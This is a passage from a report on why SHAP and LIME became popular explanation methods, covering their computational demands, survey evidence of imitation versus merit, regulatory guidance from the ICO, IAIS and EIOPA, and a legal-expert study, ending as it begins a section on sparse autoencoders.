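Conditional SHAP fits some questions better, but it takes more work. An R package such as shapr needs a separate conditional distribution of the absent features for each subset of known features. Ten features make 1,022 subsets, not counting the empty and full ones.

The analyst can shorten the work by assuming that all the features jointly follow a normal distribution, which determines every conditional distribution. With 50 features, the analyst still has to estimate 50 averages and 1,275 variances and covariances. The assumption is also wrong for features such as marital status.

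Causal SHAP requires a causal graph, a diagram of which features influence which others. With fifty features, someone has to judge for each of 1,225 pairs whether one feature directly influences the other, and in which direction. Cickovic and Serafino point out that most practical projects have no such graph. An analyst who guesses at one will still get a chart, but the chart won't show if the guess was wrong.

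The shap package offers some easier ways to account for correlation. For a linear model, the analyst can estimate how the features vary together and have the software use the estimate. For other models, SHAP's Partition setting clusters correlated features, assigns credit to each group, and then divides it among the features in the group. This does not compute conditional SHAP, because absent values still come from the reference data. But it is nearly as easy to use as the default, so an analyst with strongly correlated features cannot dismiss it as impractical. Download counts don't measure how many people use it, because it comes in the same package as the default.

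### Maintained code and its documentation

Using a popular package is often safer than writing new code, because even specialists make mistakes. Soon after LightGBM gained SHAP values, its developers corrected them for regression models in a change titled *Fix feature attributions for regression models and add Python bindings*. CatBoost's developers fixed a bug that gave one class constant scores of zero in some models trained on graphics processors. For tree models, shap automatically checks that the scores add up to the model's output, which can catch some such errors. The check cannot detect unsuitable reference data, because the scores add up whatever data the analyst supplies.

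LIME users have less of this protection because its developers have not released a new version in more than six years. Its documentation also has gaps. For example, the image version's entry for the setting that controls how LIME hides a patch of the picture reads only "TODO".

SHAP's developers document several limits, such as one explainer's assumption that features are independent. They have also removed a claim from the package's PyPI page, which once described SHAP as the "only possible consistent and locally accurate" method of its kind. These are improvements, but a user who copies three lines from a tutorial may never see the warnings on other pages.

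### Do users change the defaults?

Most of the evidence is anecdotal. In May 2024, one of shap's developers proposed that the software warn users when it cuts their reference data to 100 rows (CloseChoice, 2024, *improve transparency concerning background samples*). A reviewer replied that this happens "probably the majority of the time", so the warning would appear on most runs. The reviewer gave no count, but if the estimate is right, most users leave the limit in place. Another user had noticed the limit for tree models and tried unsuccessfully to remove it.

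Two years later, in version 0.52.0, the developers added a message about the cut, according to SHAP's *Release notes* (2026). They gave it the level "INFO", which Python hides by default.

A user of the programming site Stack Overflow asked, in *what is a masker when determining shap values in python*, what the reference data was for and what the limit on its size did. Most of the articles the user had found covered tree models, which do not require reference data, so the articles did not explain it. People who understand a setting rarely post questions about it, so examples like this show that the confusion exists but not how common it is.

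## Imitation and citation: the evidence for a bandwagon

Many analysts run LIME and SHAP partly because the software is easy to use, but they may also choose these methods because they see others using them. Surveys and reviews contain some evidence of this imitation, though most of it fits other explanations about as well.

### Packages and cascades

*The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research* (1988), by the sociologist Joan Fujimura, describes one way a method can spread. During the 1980s, many laboratories took up the theory that cancer starts when certain normal genes change. Fujimura attributed the theory's success to its being packaged with standard techniques for cutting, copying and joining DNA. A laboratory could learn these techniques, apply them to the tumours or viruses it already studied, and expect publishable results. Her explanation does not depend on the theory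 being wrong, and she did not argue that it was.

SHAP resembles such a package, with the Shapley axioms as its theory and the shap software as its technique. A researcher with a table of patient records can train a model, draw a beeswarm plot and discuss the features at the top. *Machine Learning for the Analysis of Healthy Lifestyle Data* (2026), a review of health research, found that 21 of the 22 studies that used an explanation method used SHAP. Beeswarm and bar plots were the most common charts, and plots most often showed 20 features, the default in SHAP's older summary plot.

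Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) described a different mechanism, the information cascade, in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. A cascade begins when earlier choices outweigh anything newcomers could learn from their own evidence, so copying becomes the sensible decision. After that, each new adopter makes the method look better supported without adding any evidence.

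### A cascade among banks

Suppose 100 banks choose one after another between two explanation methods, A and B, which cost the same and look equally good at the start. Each bank runs a private test that identifies the better method 70% of the time. It can see what earlier banks chose, but not their test results. If its evidence is evenly balanced, it follows its own test. Each test that favours A multiplies the odds that A is better by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33, and each test that favours B divides those odds by the same number.

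Now suppose that B is better, but the first two banks get misleading results:

| Bank | Own test favours | Earlier choices | Estimated chance that A is better | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | None | 70% | A |
| 2 | A | A | 84% | A |
| 3 | B | A, A | 70% | A |
| 4 | B | A, A, A | 70% | A |

The third bank can infer that both earlier tests favoured A, because either bank would otherwise have chosen B. Even if its own test favours B, the two tests for A outweigh it, so the third bank chooses A. The fourth bank knows this, so it learns nothing from the third bank's choice and faces the same calculation, as does every later bank. All 100 banks end up with the worse method because of two tests, although about 70% of the other 98 tests would favour B.

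The first two tests are both wrong 9% of the time and both right 49% of the time. In the remaining 42% of cases they cancel out, and the next two banks start over. The probability that the banks settle on the worse method is therefore 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.49), or about 16%. If they all published their test results and followed the majority, they would be wrong less than once in 10,000 times.

People who choose explanation methods are in a similar position. They can read that other researchers used SHAP, but they seldom learn what those researchers tried first and rejected. They may even be worse off than the banks, since the people they copy may not have tested anything.

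Cascades are fragile, however. Suppose someone publishes one more test, as accurate as the others, that favours B. The next bank whose own test favours B now has two tests on each side, so it follows its own and chooses B. If SHAP's popularity were purely a cascade, published criticism should have weakened it. Researchers have reported serious problems with SHAP for years, yet the lifestyle review found a marked increase in its use in 2025. Perhaps users do not read the criticism, or have already invested in the package. Much of the criticism also identifies flaws in SHAP without showing that an available rival would do better, so a well-informed user could reasonably keep using it.

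### Counting citations and uses

Researchers have cited the original LIME and SHAP papers tens of thousands of times each, but only about a fifth of the business papers that Ragodos and colleagues searched had used the methods they cited.

Researchers' reasons for using SHAP can also mix popularity with merit. *A comparative approach of machine learning models to predict attrition* (2025), a study of people who leave a diabetes programme, introduces SHAP as one of the most widely adopted techniques and attributes that popularity to SHAP's ability to explain both single predictions and a model's overall behaviour. A reader cannot tell from this whether the researchers would have chosen SHAP if fewer people used it.

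Reviews of applied research give a better picture of use. *Explainable AI in healthcare* (Aravindkumar, Ramadoss and colleagues, 2026) found SHAP in 21 of 36 studies of medical imaging, diagnosis and rehabilitation, ahead of Grad-CAM in about 12 and LIME in about 11. Three other reviews found much lower shares: *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, *Machine Learning in Palliative Care* and *A scoping review of AI in the classification of oral cancer*, which covers photographs of the mouth.

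| Review | Studies that used an explanation method | Studies that used SHAP | Most common named method |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Machine Learning for the Analysis of Healthy Lifestyle Data* | 22 | 21 (95%) | SHAP |
| Aravindkumar and colleagues | 36 | 21 (58%) | SHAP |
| *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* | 16 | 7 (44%) | SHAP |
| *Machine Learning in Palliative Care* | 61 | 9 (15%) | Feature importance (45 studies) |
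| *A scoping review of AI in the classification of oral cancer* | 47 | 3 (6%) | Grad-CAM (31 studies) |

These shares depend partly on how the reviewers found their studies. One of the searches by Aravindkumar and colleagues named Grad-CAM and SHAP, which would favour papers that used them. Their review also included only studies that explained a model. In the kidney disease review, 153 of 169 studies reported no explanation method, so the usual practice there was to skip explanation.

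Use of these methods is nevertheless growing. *The application of explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) in electronic health record research* (2024) reviewed 76 papers and found ten times as many using post hoc, model-agnostic methods as a similar review found in 2020. It also found that researchers varied widely in which methods they chose and why.

### Financial firms and language experts

The survey of British financial firms mentioned at the start of this report comes from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). The Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority received responses from 118 firms, 75% of which already used AI. Of those, 81% used an explanation method. The most popular were feature importance (72%) and SHAP (64%).

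These figures count firms rather than uses, so a firm that tried SHAP once counts as much as one that runs it on every loan. They also don't show why firms chose the method. Sometimes the firm may not have made the choice, since outside suppliers provided a third of the AI applications. More than half of the firms used three or more explanation methods, so the typical firm did not rely on SHAP alone.

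In *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) contacted 94 people who worked on explaining language models and interviewed 15 of them, ten from industry and five from universities, about their choices of method. All 15 used SHAP or LIME; eight named SHAP and seven named LIME. Six also used gradient-based methods such as Integrated Gradients.

Only four of the 15 said the methods were sufficient for their goals. Using them anyway does not establish herd behaviour, because Dhaini and colleagues asked whether the methods were sufficient, not whether better ones were available. An expert can be dissatisfied with SHAP and still correctly judge it the best option. Some interviewees complained that developers did not maintain the software for certain other methods, which would make switching harder.

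Dhaini and colleagues suggest that the experts may have chosen LIME and SHAP because of the tasks they worked on. Most of their projects sorted texts into categories, such as hate speech or misinformation, and both methods suit this kind of task. The researchers expect people to rely on the two methods less as they move to large language models, for which both require too much computation.

### Why 34 people chose their methods

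Moshkovitz and colleagues asked people directly why they had chosen a method. They received 43 responses to a survey about a recent project. Nine respondents had used only readable models, so the main results cover the other 34, who had used post hoc methods. Respondents could give more than one reason for choosing a particular method:

| Reason | Post hoc users (34) | Users of readable models only (9) |
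|---|---|---|
| Easy to implement or well documented | 52.9% | 55.6% |
| Popular | 47.1% | 44.4% |
| Backed by rigorous research and testing | 29.4% | 66.7% |
| User-friendly interface | 23.5% | 33.3% |

Moshkovitz and colleagues conclude that availability and community norms guide adoption more than rigour does. Their figures give some support to this, but respondents could choose more than one reason. The percentages for post hoc users correspond to 18, 16, 10 and 8 people, or 52 answers from 34 respondents, so someone who ticked "popular" may also have ticked "backed by rigorous research". Because 16 people ticked the first and only 10 the second, between 6 and 16 people cited popularity without citing research.

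The survey question also covered only why respondents chose a specific method within a class, such as SHAP within feature attribution, and not why they chose the class. None of the four reported reasons was that the method suited the research question or the data. But a researcher could have chosen feature attribution because it answered the research question, then chosen SHAP over similar methods because colleagues knew it, and the survey would have recorded only the second choice.

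Even if the 34 respondents were a random sample, the 95% confidence intervals would be wide, at about 31% to 63% for popularity and 17% to 46% for research backing. But the respondents were volunteers, and 24 worked at universities while only six worked in industry. Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge that people who found explanations useful may have been more inclined to take part. Respondents may also have been reluctant to admit copying others, in which case the 47.1% figure for popularity would be too low.

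The nine people who used only readable models cited popularity about as often as the post hoc users did. Popularity may therefore influence the choice of most technical tools, not just SHAP or LIME. The readable-model users cited research backing more than twice as often, but with nine people this is only suggestive.

Other answers show how a cascade could persist. Fifteen of the 34 post hoc users said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and eight said they did not know which method to choose. Eight had not evaluated whether their explanations were correct, and five of these assumed they were because the explanations matched expectations. Someone who cannot judge a method directly has good reason to consider what others use, but the next person can then learn very little from their choice.

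Yet 26 of the 34 said that explanations had helped them significantly or moderately, and only one said they had not helped at all. This result is much more favourable than that of the interviews. The difference may come from the questions asked, since a tool can help with a project and still fall short of what its user needs.

### What researchers work on

Moshkovitz and colleagues also analysed 617 papers on explanation from three leading machine learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR). They used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about what each paper claimed. About 77% of the papers mainly proposed a new method, but only 11% gave a formal definition of what an explanation should achieve. Although 56% claimed to test faithfulness, just 11% reported a study with human users.

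The researchers checked 25 of the language model's answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them. That accuracy is good enough to show that most papers propose new methods, but the smaller figures are less reliable. If the model wrongly answered "yes" for one paper in 20, nearly half of an 11% result could be false positives.

Fujimura's account is one way to interpret this pattern. A research group can propose a method and compare it with a few others in time for a conference deadline. Deciding what a good explanation is, or recruiting users to test one, takes longer and may not lead to a paper. Moshkovitz and colleagues consider the objection that deep learning also advanced through trial and error before anyone had a theory of it. They reply that deep learning researchers could see whether predictions improved, whereas explanation researchers lack such a clear signal. This lack of feedback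 also makes a mistaken cascade hard to correct.

The papers' topics don't match the methods that surveyed users used, which complicates the idea that practitioners simply follow researchers. Only 18% of the papers were mainly about feature attribution or saliency maps, while 31% were about concept-based explanations, including sparse autoencoders. Among the users, 70.6% used feature attribution and 29.4% used concept-based explanations. Practitioners may be following an older research trend, or feature attribution may be more useful for their work.

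### Other explanations for the same figures

The match between a method and the type of data explains much of the variation between fields. Aravindkumar and colleagues found that researchers mostly used heat maps for images, and SHAP and LIME for diagnosis and rehabilitation data, which are often tables. The oral cancer review shows the same pattern, as does *Brain Tumor Segmentation and Grading on MRI Using Deep Learning*, which describes Grad-CAM as the standard choice for brain scans. SHAP appears in only 3 of the 47 studies of mouth photographs, fewer than we would expect if researchers simply copied the most famous method.

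The models common in finance are also well suited to SHAP. Gradient boosting accounted for 32% of the AI applications in the Bank of England survey, more than three times the share of the next most common type. TreeSHAP handles such models well, so many firms would probably use SHAP even if each chose independently.

But researchers mostly read papers in their own field, so a cascade within each field could also produce different favourites for images and tables. Data type does not easily explain why SHAP's share was 95% in the lifestyle review and 15% in the palliative care review, since feature importance and SHAP both apply to tables. The age of the studies may explain some of that gap. A method can also suit the type of data without suiting the question being asked.

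Pressure from reviewers and supervisors could also lead people to choose the same method. An author may include a SHAP plot because journal reviewers expect one, and a firm may use SHAP because it expects its supervisor to recognize the name. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues describe international guidance under which insurers might have to use tools such as Shapley values or LIME alongside complex AI systems. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, however, only three of the 34 post hoc users listed regulatory compliance as a goal. Because so few respondents worked in industry, the survey is weak evidence about banks and insurers.

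Bikhchandani and colleagues distinguished cascades from such pressure and from the benefits of using what others use, such as comparable results and familiar charts. These benefits grow with popularity, though results are comparable only if they come from the same version of SHAP and similar reference data.

The variety of methods in use is the best evidence against a monoculture. The post hoc users surveyed by Moshkovitz and colleagues named 40 methods in all. Their 24 mentions of feature attribution covered 16 techniques, so no single technique can have had more than nine mentions, which would be surprisingly few if everyone were copying the same choice. Many of the health studies also combined two or more methods.

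### A selection framework that favours SHAP

Someone could also reach SHAP by comparing the options systematically. Mestre, Albert and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability Solution Space*, scored five methods for a bank system that must decide within 200 milliseconds whether to block a card payment. They rated each method from 1 to 5 on seven properties, including how faithful it is to the model and how easy it is to understand. They then combined the ratings into scores for compliance staff (C), users (U) and developers (D), and raised the first two because the system blocks payments automatically. The overall score was

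0.4C + 0.4U + 0.2D

Extracting simple rules from the model scored highest at 3.90, followed by SHAP at 3.82 and counterfactuals at 3.80. LIME scored 3.56, and showing similar past transactions scored 3.52. SHAP became the recommended default only after Mestre and colleagues multiplied each score by a rating for computational efficiency. SHAP, rated 4 for efficiency, got about 15.3, while counterfactuals, rated 3, got about 11.4, and rule extraction, rated 2, got 7.8. If SHAP had been rated 3, it would have nearly tied with counterfactuals.

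Efficiency is a legitimate reason to prefer SHAP when the bank has 200 milliseconds and processes millions of payments a day, but it matters less for a loan decision that takes an afternoon. The result is also weak evidence of SHAP's general merit, because the ratings came from published literature and expert judgement rather than new tests. If that literature overrates SHAP, the framework will too. Mestre and colleagues reached a similar recommendation for a system that predicts which employees will leave, but they used the same basic scoring scheme, so the agreement is not independent confirmation.

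Their full recommendation, which is more careful than "use SHAP", is to run SHAP on every payment, generate counterfactuals when a customer disputes a blocked payment or an analyst reviews it, and extract rules once a week for auditors.

### How to separate imitation from merit

Existing surveys would be easy to improve by asking people their main reason for choosing a method, which alternatives they considered, and whether they had tested the method on their own question. A random sample of about 385 people would be enough to estimate the share who choose mainly by popularity to within five percentage points. But people may not know, or may not admit, why they chose a method, so a more convincing study would change what they see and observe which method they choose.

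Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) let thousands of people download unfamiliar songs and showed some of them how often earlier participants had downloaded each one. The counts made popular songs more popular, and different songs became hits in separate groups that had started under the same conditions. Quality still mattered, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well.

Researchers could adapt this design to explanation methods. They would give data scientists a loan model and a precise question, such as what a refused applicant could change to get approved. Participants would choose between several methods, each of which runs with one command, so that ease of use could not affect the choice. The methods would need made-up names, because participants already know that SHAP is popular. The researchers would randomly vary two things:

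- Some participants would see high download counts for a method that answers the question well, and others would see the same counts attached to one that answers it badly.
- Half of each group would also see the results of a test showing which method answers the question correctly.

If choices followed the download counts even when participants had seen the test results, that would be strong evidence of imitation. If the counts mattered only when participants had no test results, they would be using popularity in place of the evidence they lacked, as the banks do in a cascade. With about 170 people in each group, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 65% in the share choosing a method.

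Such an experiment could show that data scientists imitate one another, but not how much of SHAP's actual popularity came from imitation. Measuring that would also require records of real choices over time. When a software library adds a method, for instance, the method immediately becomes easier to use but no better at answering questions. If use then rose suddenly among that library's users, with no similar rise elsewhere, the increase would measure the effect of convenience. Researchers could then check whether people who join a new team switch to its preferred method, and whether they switch less often when the team has published tests of how well its method works.

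## Official guidance that names particular tools

A bank or insurer may also choose SHAP or LIME because it thinks its supervisor expects it to. The main European laws on automated decisions require explanations without naming a method, but several supervisors have named SHAP and LIME in their guidance, usually as examples and with warnings.

### What the law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers fully automated decisions with serious effects, such as the refusal of a loan. When such decisions are allowed, Article 22 generally lets the person affected ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the result. A right to an explanation appears only in a recital, which is introductory text that isn't binding on its own, so lawyers argued for years about whether the right existed. Article 15 separately entitles people to meaningful information about the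 logic behind these decisions.

The Court of Justice of the European Union resolved much of that argument in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to assess their data. A complicated formula would not be enough, but an account of how far different personal data would have changed the result might be. The Court did not prescribe a technique, but the explanation it described is closer to a counterfactual than to a chart of SHAP scores. An unfaithful explanation would not describe the procedure actually used.

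The EU AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including those that score people's credit. Article 13 requires suppliers to make these systems transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret their outputs. Article 86 gives people a right to a clear explanation of the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. Under the Act as passed in 2024, both articles were to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers have since moved to postpone the main duties on high-risk systems, including Article 13, to December 2027.

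Neither article mentions SHAP or LIME. Pavlidis (2025), a professor of EU law, notes that the exact techniques still have to be determined and tested in practice. Firms therefore have a legal duty to explain but little instruction on how, so any example from a supervisor is attractive.

### British advice on choosing a tool

In 2020 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces UK data protection law, and the Alan Turing Institute published *Explaining decisions made with AI*. *Task 3*, its advice for technical teams, begins with the choice of model. It states that standards in financial services largely require fully transparent systems for loan decisions. More generally, it advises organisations that process social or demographic data to prioritise readable models and avoid black boxes.

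An organisation that still wants a black box has to work through the ICO's checklist. It must confirm that its explanation tools suit the application, and tell the people affected that the tools do not give a full picture. The ICO also asks whether the team has tested whether tools such as LIME and SHAP inform or mislead people. The checklist also covers counterfactual tools. A bank that followed this advice would probably build a readable loan model and not need SHAP.

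A companion table, *Annexe 3*, describes the uses and limits of 11 kinds of explanation tool. It warns that nobody has settled how to define LIME's neighbourhood, and that SHAP's sampling assumes independent features. It recommends counterfactuals for decisions about things people can change, with loans and credit scoring as examples. The table overstates SHAP's strengths when it says that SHAP's axioms guarantee an accurate measure of each feature's effect, and that its picture of a single prediction is more comprehensive than that of "any other post-hoc explanation tool". The axioms do not guarantee accuracy, because they do not determine how to fill in absent features.

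This advice may soon change. The ICO put it under review after the Data (Use and Access) Act became law in June 2025, and from March to May 2026 it consulted on separate draft guidance about automated decisions (ICO, 2026). In the draft, the ICO warns organisations against overly technical explanations of algorithms, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*. Regulations in force since 12 May 2026 also require a code of practice on AI and automated decisions (Digital Watch, *Data Protection Act regulations bring AI code requirement into force*). *AdTech 3.0* (2026), an ICO report on online advertising from 13 November, still described the ICO's new guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

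### What the insurance supervisors wrote

The International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS), which sets standards for supervisors around the world, published its *Application Paper on the supervision of artificial intelligence* (2025) in July of that year. It tells supervisors to require meaningful explanations from insurers, then suggests strategies that insurers can adopt:

- Use only AI systems that are simple and explainable.
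- Use complex systems only to challenge and fine-tune traditional models.
- Make the deployment of complex systems conditional on also deploying tools "such as Shapley values" or LIME.

The last of these comes closer than any other guidance discussed here to requiring a particular method. But it is one option among several, and an insurer could set the condition for itself. The IAIS adds that insurers need to consider and document the tools' limitations, and could choose a simpler model if the risks are high or the tools are inadequate.

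The IAIS is less cautious in a table of examples. It lists SHAP under "Appropriate explainability approach" for underwriting, the process of deciding whom to insure and at what price. In the suggested explanation to a customer, the main influences on their premium were driving history (40% impact), vehicle type (30%) and location (20%). The IAIS repeats in a note to the table that the tools have limitations.

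SHAP does not produce percentages like these. Its scores are amounts above or below an average, and an analyst has to convert them, for example by dropping the signs and dividing each amount by the total. Two invented customers show what this conversion can hide:

| | Customer A | Customer B |
|---|---|---|
| Average premium | £600 | £600 |
| Driving history | +£80 | +£80 |
| Vehicle type | +£60 | −£60 |
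| Location | +£40 | −£40 |
| Everything else | +£20 | +£20 |
| Premium | £800 | £600 |

Each customer's amounts add up to £200 when the plus and minus signs are ignored, so both would get the IAIS's sentence word for word. Customer B could conclude that their car makes the policy expensive, when it saves them £60. Neither customer learns what would reduce the premium.

In August 2025 the EU's insurance authority, EIOPA, published its *Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management* for national supervisors. The Opinion covers most uses of AI in insurance other than those the AI Act treats as high-risk, such as pricing life and health insurance for individuals. EIOPA first suggests readable algorithms, then allows explanation tools that work on any model, provided that insurers document and address the tools' assumptions and limitations. LIME and SHAP appear only in a footnote, as techniques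 that "could be used". EIOPA states that the Opinion sets no new requirements.

EIOPA loosely describes such tools as a way to explain the "inner functioning" of complex systems, but LIME and KernelSHAP only observe how outputs respond to inputs. The footnote describes LIME and SHAP as tools for local explanations, which cover particular cases, while EIOPA expects insurers to be able to give supervisors and auditors a comprehensive account of the whole system. Running LIME on a few customers would not meet that expectation.

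The EIOPA and IAIS documents shouldn't count as two independent judgements in favour of SHAP and LIME. EIOPA says it aligned its expectations with the work of bodies including the IAIS, and the two documents describe the tools in very similar words. Both also suggest using complex models to challenge and fine-tune traditional ones.

### Documenting the limitations

A firm told to document the limitations of its tools could start with the Bank for International Settlements paper of September 2025. In it, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list five:

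- An explanation may not match what the model actually did.
- A small change in the input can produce a very different explanation.
- An explanation may not hold for a wider population.
- There is no accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct or complete.
- A misleading explanation can look plausible.

This list is useful, but a bank can't learn from it which of the problems affect its own loan model. A compliance officer could copy all five into every model's file without testing anything. In the simulation by Bank of England staff, even mild correlations between features disrupted SHAP's rankings, so a bank that wants to address the limitations, rather than just record them, has to examine its own data and model.

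The same paper supports giving customers counterfactual explanations. It cites Singaporean guidance from 2020 that technical explanations may not be enough for an average consumer. The paper's example of a better explanation is that the bank would have approved the mortgage if the applicant's average debt had been 15% lower.

ISO/IEC TS 6254:2025, an international technical specification on explaining AI systems, takes a broader approach. It describes a range of methods and gives guidance on which apply to which objectives, for different groups of people and at different stages of a system's life. This guidance is closer to a test of suitability than a short list of popular tools would be.

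Guidance that works for a table of customer data may also fail for a chatbot. In *Current XAI Methods Cannot Satisfy Financial AI Explainability Requirements*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) examine six sets of financial rules and guidance and argue that post hoc methods cannot explain large language models well enough to meet them. One reason they give is that exact SHAP scores take too long to compute when every word or part of a word counts as a feature. Approximations avoid this problem, so it does not rule out SHAP on its own. The IAIS and EIOPA already accept that some complex systems cannot be fully explained, and suggest measures such as human oversight instead.

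### How an example can become a compliance item

Readers sometimes drop the caution in these documents. One industry commentary called EIOPA's footnote an "explicit endorsement" of LIME and SHAP, although EIOPA wrote only that firms could use them. A Swiss legal commentary advises banks to include SHAP and LIME tests.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues summarize the IAIS option of making deployment conditional on Shapley values or LIME. They keep the word "could" and the warning about limitations, but leave out the sentence that introduces the option as one of several strategies for insurers to choose from. This changes the emphasis, because the option now appears as a separate point in a list that begins with what supervisors should require, and a reader could take it for a condition that a supervisor might impose. They also repeat the explanation with the 40%, 30% and 20% impacts as an example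 of what consumers can learn from SHAP.

A compliance officer at a bank, for example, might have to turn "meaningful explanation" into something that staff can check. Staff can answer yes or no to "Did we run SHAP or LIME?", but they need expertise and a test to answer "Does this method answer the applicant's question?" The officer might therefore put the easier question on a form, and the purchasing department might copy it into its questions for software suppliers. The suppliers would add a SHAP chart so that they could answer yes. An auditor would later confirm that the chart exists, but by then nobody would be asking whether SHAP suits the decision.

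Fear of blame could also lead banks to choose tools named in official guidance. If a SHAP explanation turns out to be wrong, the bank can say that it used a tool the guidance names. A bank that chose a less familiar method would have to defend its choice without that support, even if the method had performed better in its tests.

There is very little direct evidence that firms choose tools because official guidance names them. The commentaries show that a reader can take permission to use a tool as a recommendation, but not that firms act on that reading. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed mostly academic users of post hoc methods, and only 8.8% named compliance as a goal.

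The timing also suggests that much of the influence went from firms to supervisors. SHAP was already the second most popular explanation method among British financial firms in 2024, before the IAIS and EIOPA published their documents. Supervisors may have named SHAP and LIME because firms were already using them. Official mention could still help keep the two methods in use and spread them to firms that had not yet chosen a method.

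Suppliers' questionnaires and audit reports from before and after August 2025 would be better evidence. Researchers could check whether questionnaires that once called for "an explanation" now call for SHAP, and whether auditors ask how the firm tested it. Two years after its Opinion, EIOPA plans to examine how far national supervisors' practices have converged. If it asks which tools supervisors accept, and on what evidence, the answers could show whether its footnote has become a rule in practice.

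### Legal experts judge SHAP against the GDPR

Even if a bank runs SHAP to comply, the result may not satisfy a lawyer. For *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) asked GDPR experts to judge explanations of refused loans. They contacted about 30 people, received nine usable questionnaires and held six follow-up interviews of about half an hour each.

The experts played the part of a bank's internal legal adviser. The bank's model was a random forest trained on German credit data, and it was right about 81.5% of the time. Each expert saw explanations of one correct refusal and one mistaken one. All nine saw a SHAP chart of the model's overall behaviour, plus two of three kinds of explanation for the individual decision:

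- A SHAP chart for that applicant (eight experts).
- Counterfactual examples from a tool called DiCE, which show similar applicants whom the model would have accepted (six experts).
- If-then rules from a tool called LORE, one giving the reason for the refusal and one showing what would change it (four experts).

The overall SHAP chart did worst. The experts generally found it would be unclear to an average customer and would not help them contest the decision or check whether it was lawful. One suspected the chart was misleading, because it seemed to imply that moving money from a savings account to a current account would improve the chance of getting credit.

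Respondents were evenly divided on whether the individual SHAP chart would let a customer contest the decision, but most judged it inadequate for checking lawfulness and fairness. One expert thought it would at least show customers where to ask further questions.

DiCE did slightly better on contesting a decision, with a small majority in favour, but it also failed on lawfulness. One expert said DiCE would please customers by showing them how to improve their chances, but found it no help in assessing the risk of discrimination. For LORE, half of the answers on contesting a decision were negative and the rest undecided.

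State and colleagues could not say that any of the methods complied with the GDPR, and they did not show that SHAP violates it, since nine experts cannot settle a legal question and the bank was imaginary. Some objections concerned presentation, and several experts wanted plain text instead of charts. The researchers designed the study before the Court's ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, which might have changed how the experts judged the counterfactuals.

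Popularity also influenced the study's choice of methods. State and colleagues included SHAP partly because it is so widely used, citing 193 million downloads of its package against 1.5 million for DiCE. It makes sense to test methods that people use, but if other researchers choose in the same way, lawyers and supervisors will keep learning most about the methods that are already common.

### Should regulators name tools at all?

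Witzel, Gonnet and Snider (2024), in *Explainable AI Policy*, a paper for the Canadian think tank CIGI, argue that policymakers have accepted post hoc methods too readily. They say official documents rarely distinguish these methods from readable models, and call post hoc explanations "guestimates" that may conceal bias. They think these methods should be a last resort, if allowed at all, in areas such as lending, policing and health care. They predict that regulators who do not follow new technology will favour "the known, tried and true", and so encourage black boxes because these are easy and widely accepted.

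All three are executives at PolyML, a company with a rival approach, where they serve as chief executive, chief data scientist and chief technology officer. Their paper promotes a new category of method that picks out the most important features before training. They claim this leaves no guessing about how the model reaches its results. That does not follow, because knowing which inputs a model uses does not reveal how it uses them, as shown by the earlier pair of loan models, which had income as their only input.

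Their commercial interest does not make the rest of the criticism wrong. Rudin made a similar case for readable models, and Chung, Chung and colleagues (2024) also find that rules make explanation central to compliance while explanation methods often give wrong or incomplete results. But the charge that officials ignore readable models is less fair to the guidance described here. The ICO recommended them for social data in 2020, and in 2025 the IAIS and EIOPA listed them as an alternative to explaining a black box.

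Witzel and colleagues also want policy to be more specific, but this could backfire. They see progress in an AI Act amendment, adopted by the European Parliament in 2023, that would have required suppliers to use all available technical means, in line with the "generally acknowledged state of art", to make outputs interpretable. If courts had treated the most popular methods as the state of the art, SHAP could have become nearly compulsory. The final Article 13 omits this requirement, although Article 8 still requires suppliers to take the state of the art into account.

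Regulators have good reasons to give examples. A small insurer with no research staff may not know where to begin if its supervisor asks only for "meaningful" explanations. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that existing rules on managing models are mostly general and often do not mention explainability, and that the lack of established methods makes the rules harder to meet. Naming a tool in guidance is also less risky than naming it in a law, because guidance is easier to revise when better methods appear. The ICO tells readers that the field is developing quickly and that they will need to look beyond its table.

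The risk of creating a default depends partly on how regulators present their examples. The IAIS table lists one approach for each insurance task, such as SHAP for underwriting. The ICO's table lists 11 kinds of tool and what each is good for, so a bank has to choose among them but can see, for example, that counterfactuals suit loan decisions.

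## How sparse autoencoders work and why they spread

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues were calling sparse autoencoders "a popular technique" in *SAEBench* by July 2025, less than two years after the papers that drew attention to their use on language models. No supervisor had promoted the technique, and none of the guidance described earlier names it.

### Neurons with several meanings

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each one. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) found that the obvious approach of studying these numbers one neuron at a time often fails. In a small language model they had trained, a single neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

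One possible reason a single neuron responds to several unrelated concepts is superposition. On this hypothesis, a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, meaning its own combination of neurons. A space with 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but for many more that are nearly at right angles. Concepts stored this way interfere slightly when they occur together, but this does little harm if each concept is rare, as Korean text and DNA sequences are in most collections of English writing.

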